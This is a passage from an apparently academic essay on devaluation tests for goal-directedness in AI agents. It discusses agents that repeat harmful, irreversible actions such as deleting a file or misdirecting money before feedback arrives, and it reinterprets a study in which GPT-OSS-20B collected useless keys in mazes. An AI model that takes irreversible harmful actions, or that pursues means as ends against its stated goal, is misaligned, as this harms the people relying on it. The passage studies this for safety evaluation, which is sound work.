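A latent-state agent could still pass. If blue tokens often became worthless during training, it could have learned to pick B whenever that happens, without any record of what C produces. Akam and colleagues suggest making this harder in the two-step task by sometimes reversing where the buttons lead. The equivalent here is to change which actions produce which tokens in every episode. With six actions and three kinds of token, each produced by two actions, there are 90 possible arrangements. Any one of the three kinds can be the worthless one, which gives 270 combinations. The experimenter can keep some of these out of training and use them for the test. An agent that passes has probably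 combined what it learned about actions with what it learned about tokens. But it learned both within the episode, so its success is weak evidence about a preference that training had stored in its weights.

The transfer test also cannot show why the agent chose A or C before it saw the bad result. An agent might act out of habit until something surprises it, and only then start to plan. The bad result would already have surprised it by the time it chose between C and B. Passing the test would then show that the agent knew what C produced, but not that it had been acting on that knowledge.

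An agent can also fail for reasons other than habit. It may never have learned what C produces, or it may reasonably attribute one worthless token to chance if rewards were unreliable in training.

### When the speed of stopping matters

One could also accept all four premises but doubt that the conclusion matters. Someone responsible for an agent's safety may care little whether the agent represented an outcome. They want to know how soon it will stop once things go wrong, and a rewarded test measures that directly.

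For many purposes this is right. In the 20-trial example with three agents, the fast model-free learner earned nearly as much as the goal-directed agent, while the slow one earned nothing. The large practical difference is between the two model-free learners, even though an ideal test without feedback would put them in the same category. A rewarded test would also identify an agent that keeps responding despite bad results, like the rats that Nelson and Killcross called compulsive.

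But some harms occur on the first action. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file, or sends money to the wrong account, can't undo the harm by learning quickly from the result. The fast learner picks the devalued action on its first trial as reliably as the slow one, so the two are equally dangerous if that action is irreversible.

An agent with frozen weights may also repeat its first mistake in every episode, because it learns only in its hidden state or context and loses what it learned when the episode ends. Over 1,000 separate episodes of 20 trials, the fast learner would take the devalued action 1,000 times and the slow learner 20,000 times. If the action deletes a file, 1,000 times is still too many. The goal-directed agent would avoid the action every time, provided that it knew the outcome's new value at the start of each episode.

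How quickly an agent stops taking a devalued action in a test may also not predict well how quickly it would stop elsewhere. In a typical rewarded test, the result arrives immediately after the choice. If it arrived ten choices later, the fast learner would take the devalued action 11 times before it could react. If the harm fell on someone else and the agent never observed it, the agent would not react at all. Alver and Precup note that meta-learners of this type do badly when rewards are rare, because they get little information for updating their beliefs. They also cite an experiment in which a meta-learner trained to make a simulated ant robot walk forwards could not make it walk backwards. An agent may therefore adapt within one trial to the kinds of change it met in training, but adapt slowly or never to other kinds.

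So the practical objection justifies running a rewarded test, but as a measure of something other than goal-directedness. An experimenter interested in safety needs to know how often the agent takes the harmful action before any feedback, and how many more times it does so afterwards. A total over the whole test combines the two numbers.

### The useless key

Both objections concern whether a means has become an end in itself. Arghal and colleagues found that the language model GPT-OSS-20B picked up a useless key in 17% of runs through mazes with no door. This might be read as a failed devaluation test, in which the model had come to treat keys as a goal in themselves.

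This isn't a devaluation result, because the key never lost any value. The key was useless from the start of every run without a door, and the runs with a door were separate tasks. The runs with a door aren't a matched control either, because a locked door blocked the way to the goal and the model had to fetch the key to finish. Its 100% pickup rate in those runs reflects the maze layout as well as any general tendency to collect keys.

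The instructions may have contributed. They explained that keys open doors, included an example maze containing both, and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it could open a door. They also said that this applied if a door blocked the path, and they asked for the shortest route. Following them correctly meant ignoring the key, but the model might have overlooked the condition and fetched the key because it seemed to be part of the task. Arghal and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the model had learned a general association between keys and progress in games, which the stated goal did not always override.

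They also built mazes with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. This was not a mistake, since both routes were equally short, and a cautious agent might prefer the one with the key in case it proved useful. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in identical mazes without a key. With about 100 runs of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance.

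The study avoids the problem of relearning. Each maze contained one key, so the model could not have learned from an earlier useless key in the same run, and the 17% is in effect a first-choice measure. For the same reason, the study leaves open the practical question of how soon the model would stop collecting useless keys. Answering it would require a maze with many useless keys and a count of how many the model collects after finding that the first one opens nothing.

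Even a proper devaluation test would not settle whether an agent that keeps fetching keys after the doors have gone is following a habit or now values keys as an end. In the latter case, its behaviour is goal-directed. Moving the key can help to distinguish the two. A habit of walking a particular route would take the agent to the key's old position, while an agent with the key as its goal would go to the new one. GPT-OSS-20B had not practised any route in these mazes, so a route habit can't explain its detours, but a general tendency to approach keys could.

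An experimenter could combine these ideas by using two unfamiliar objects, a disc and a rod, that both open the same gates. Once the agent has learned to collect them, the experimenter removes the gates. An agent that sees this and understands what the objects are for should ignore both from the start. If the agent collects a disc, finds nothing to open and then ignores the rod as well, it has probably connected both objects with the gates, though this inference needs the same controls as in the token example. If it keeps collecting both, wherever the experimenter puts them, collecting them may well have become a goal in itself.
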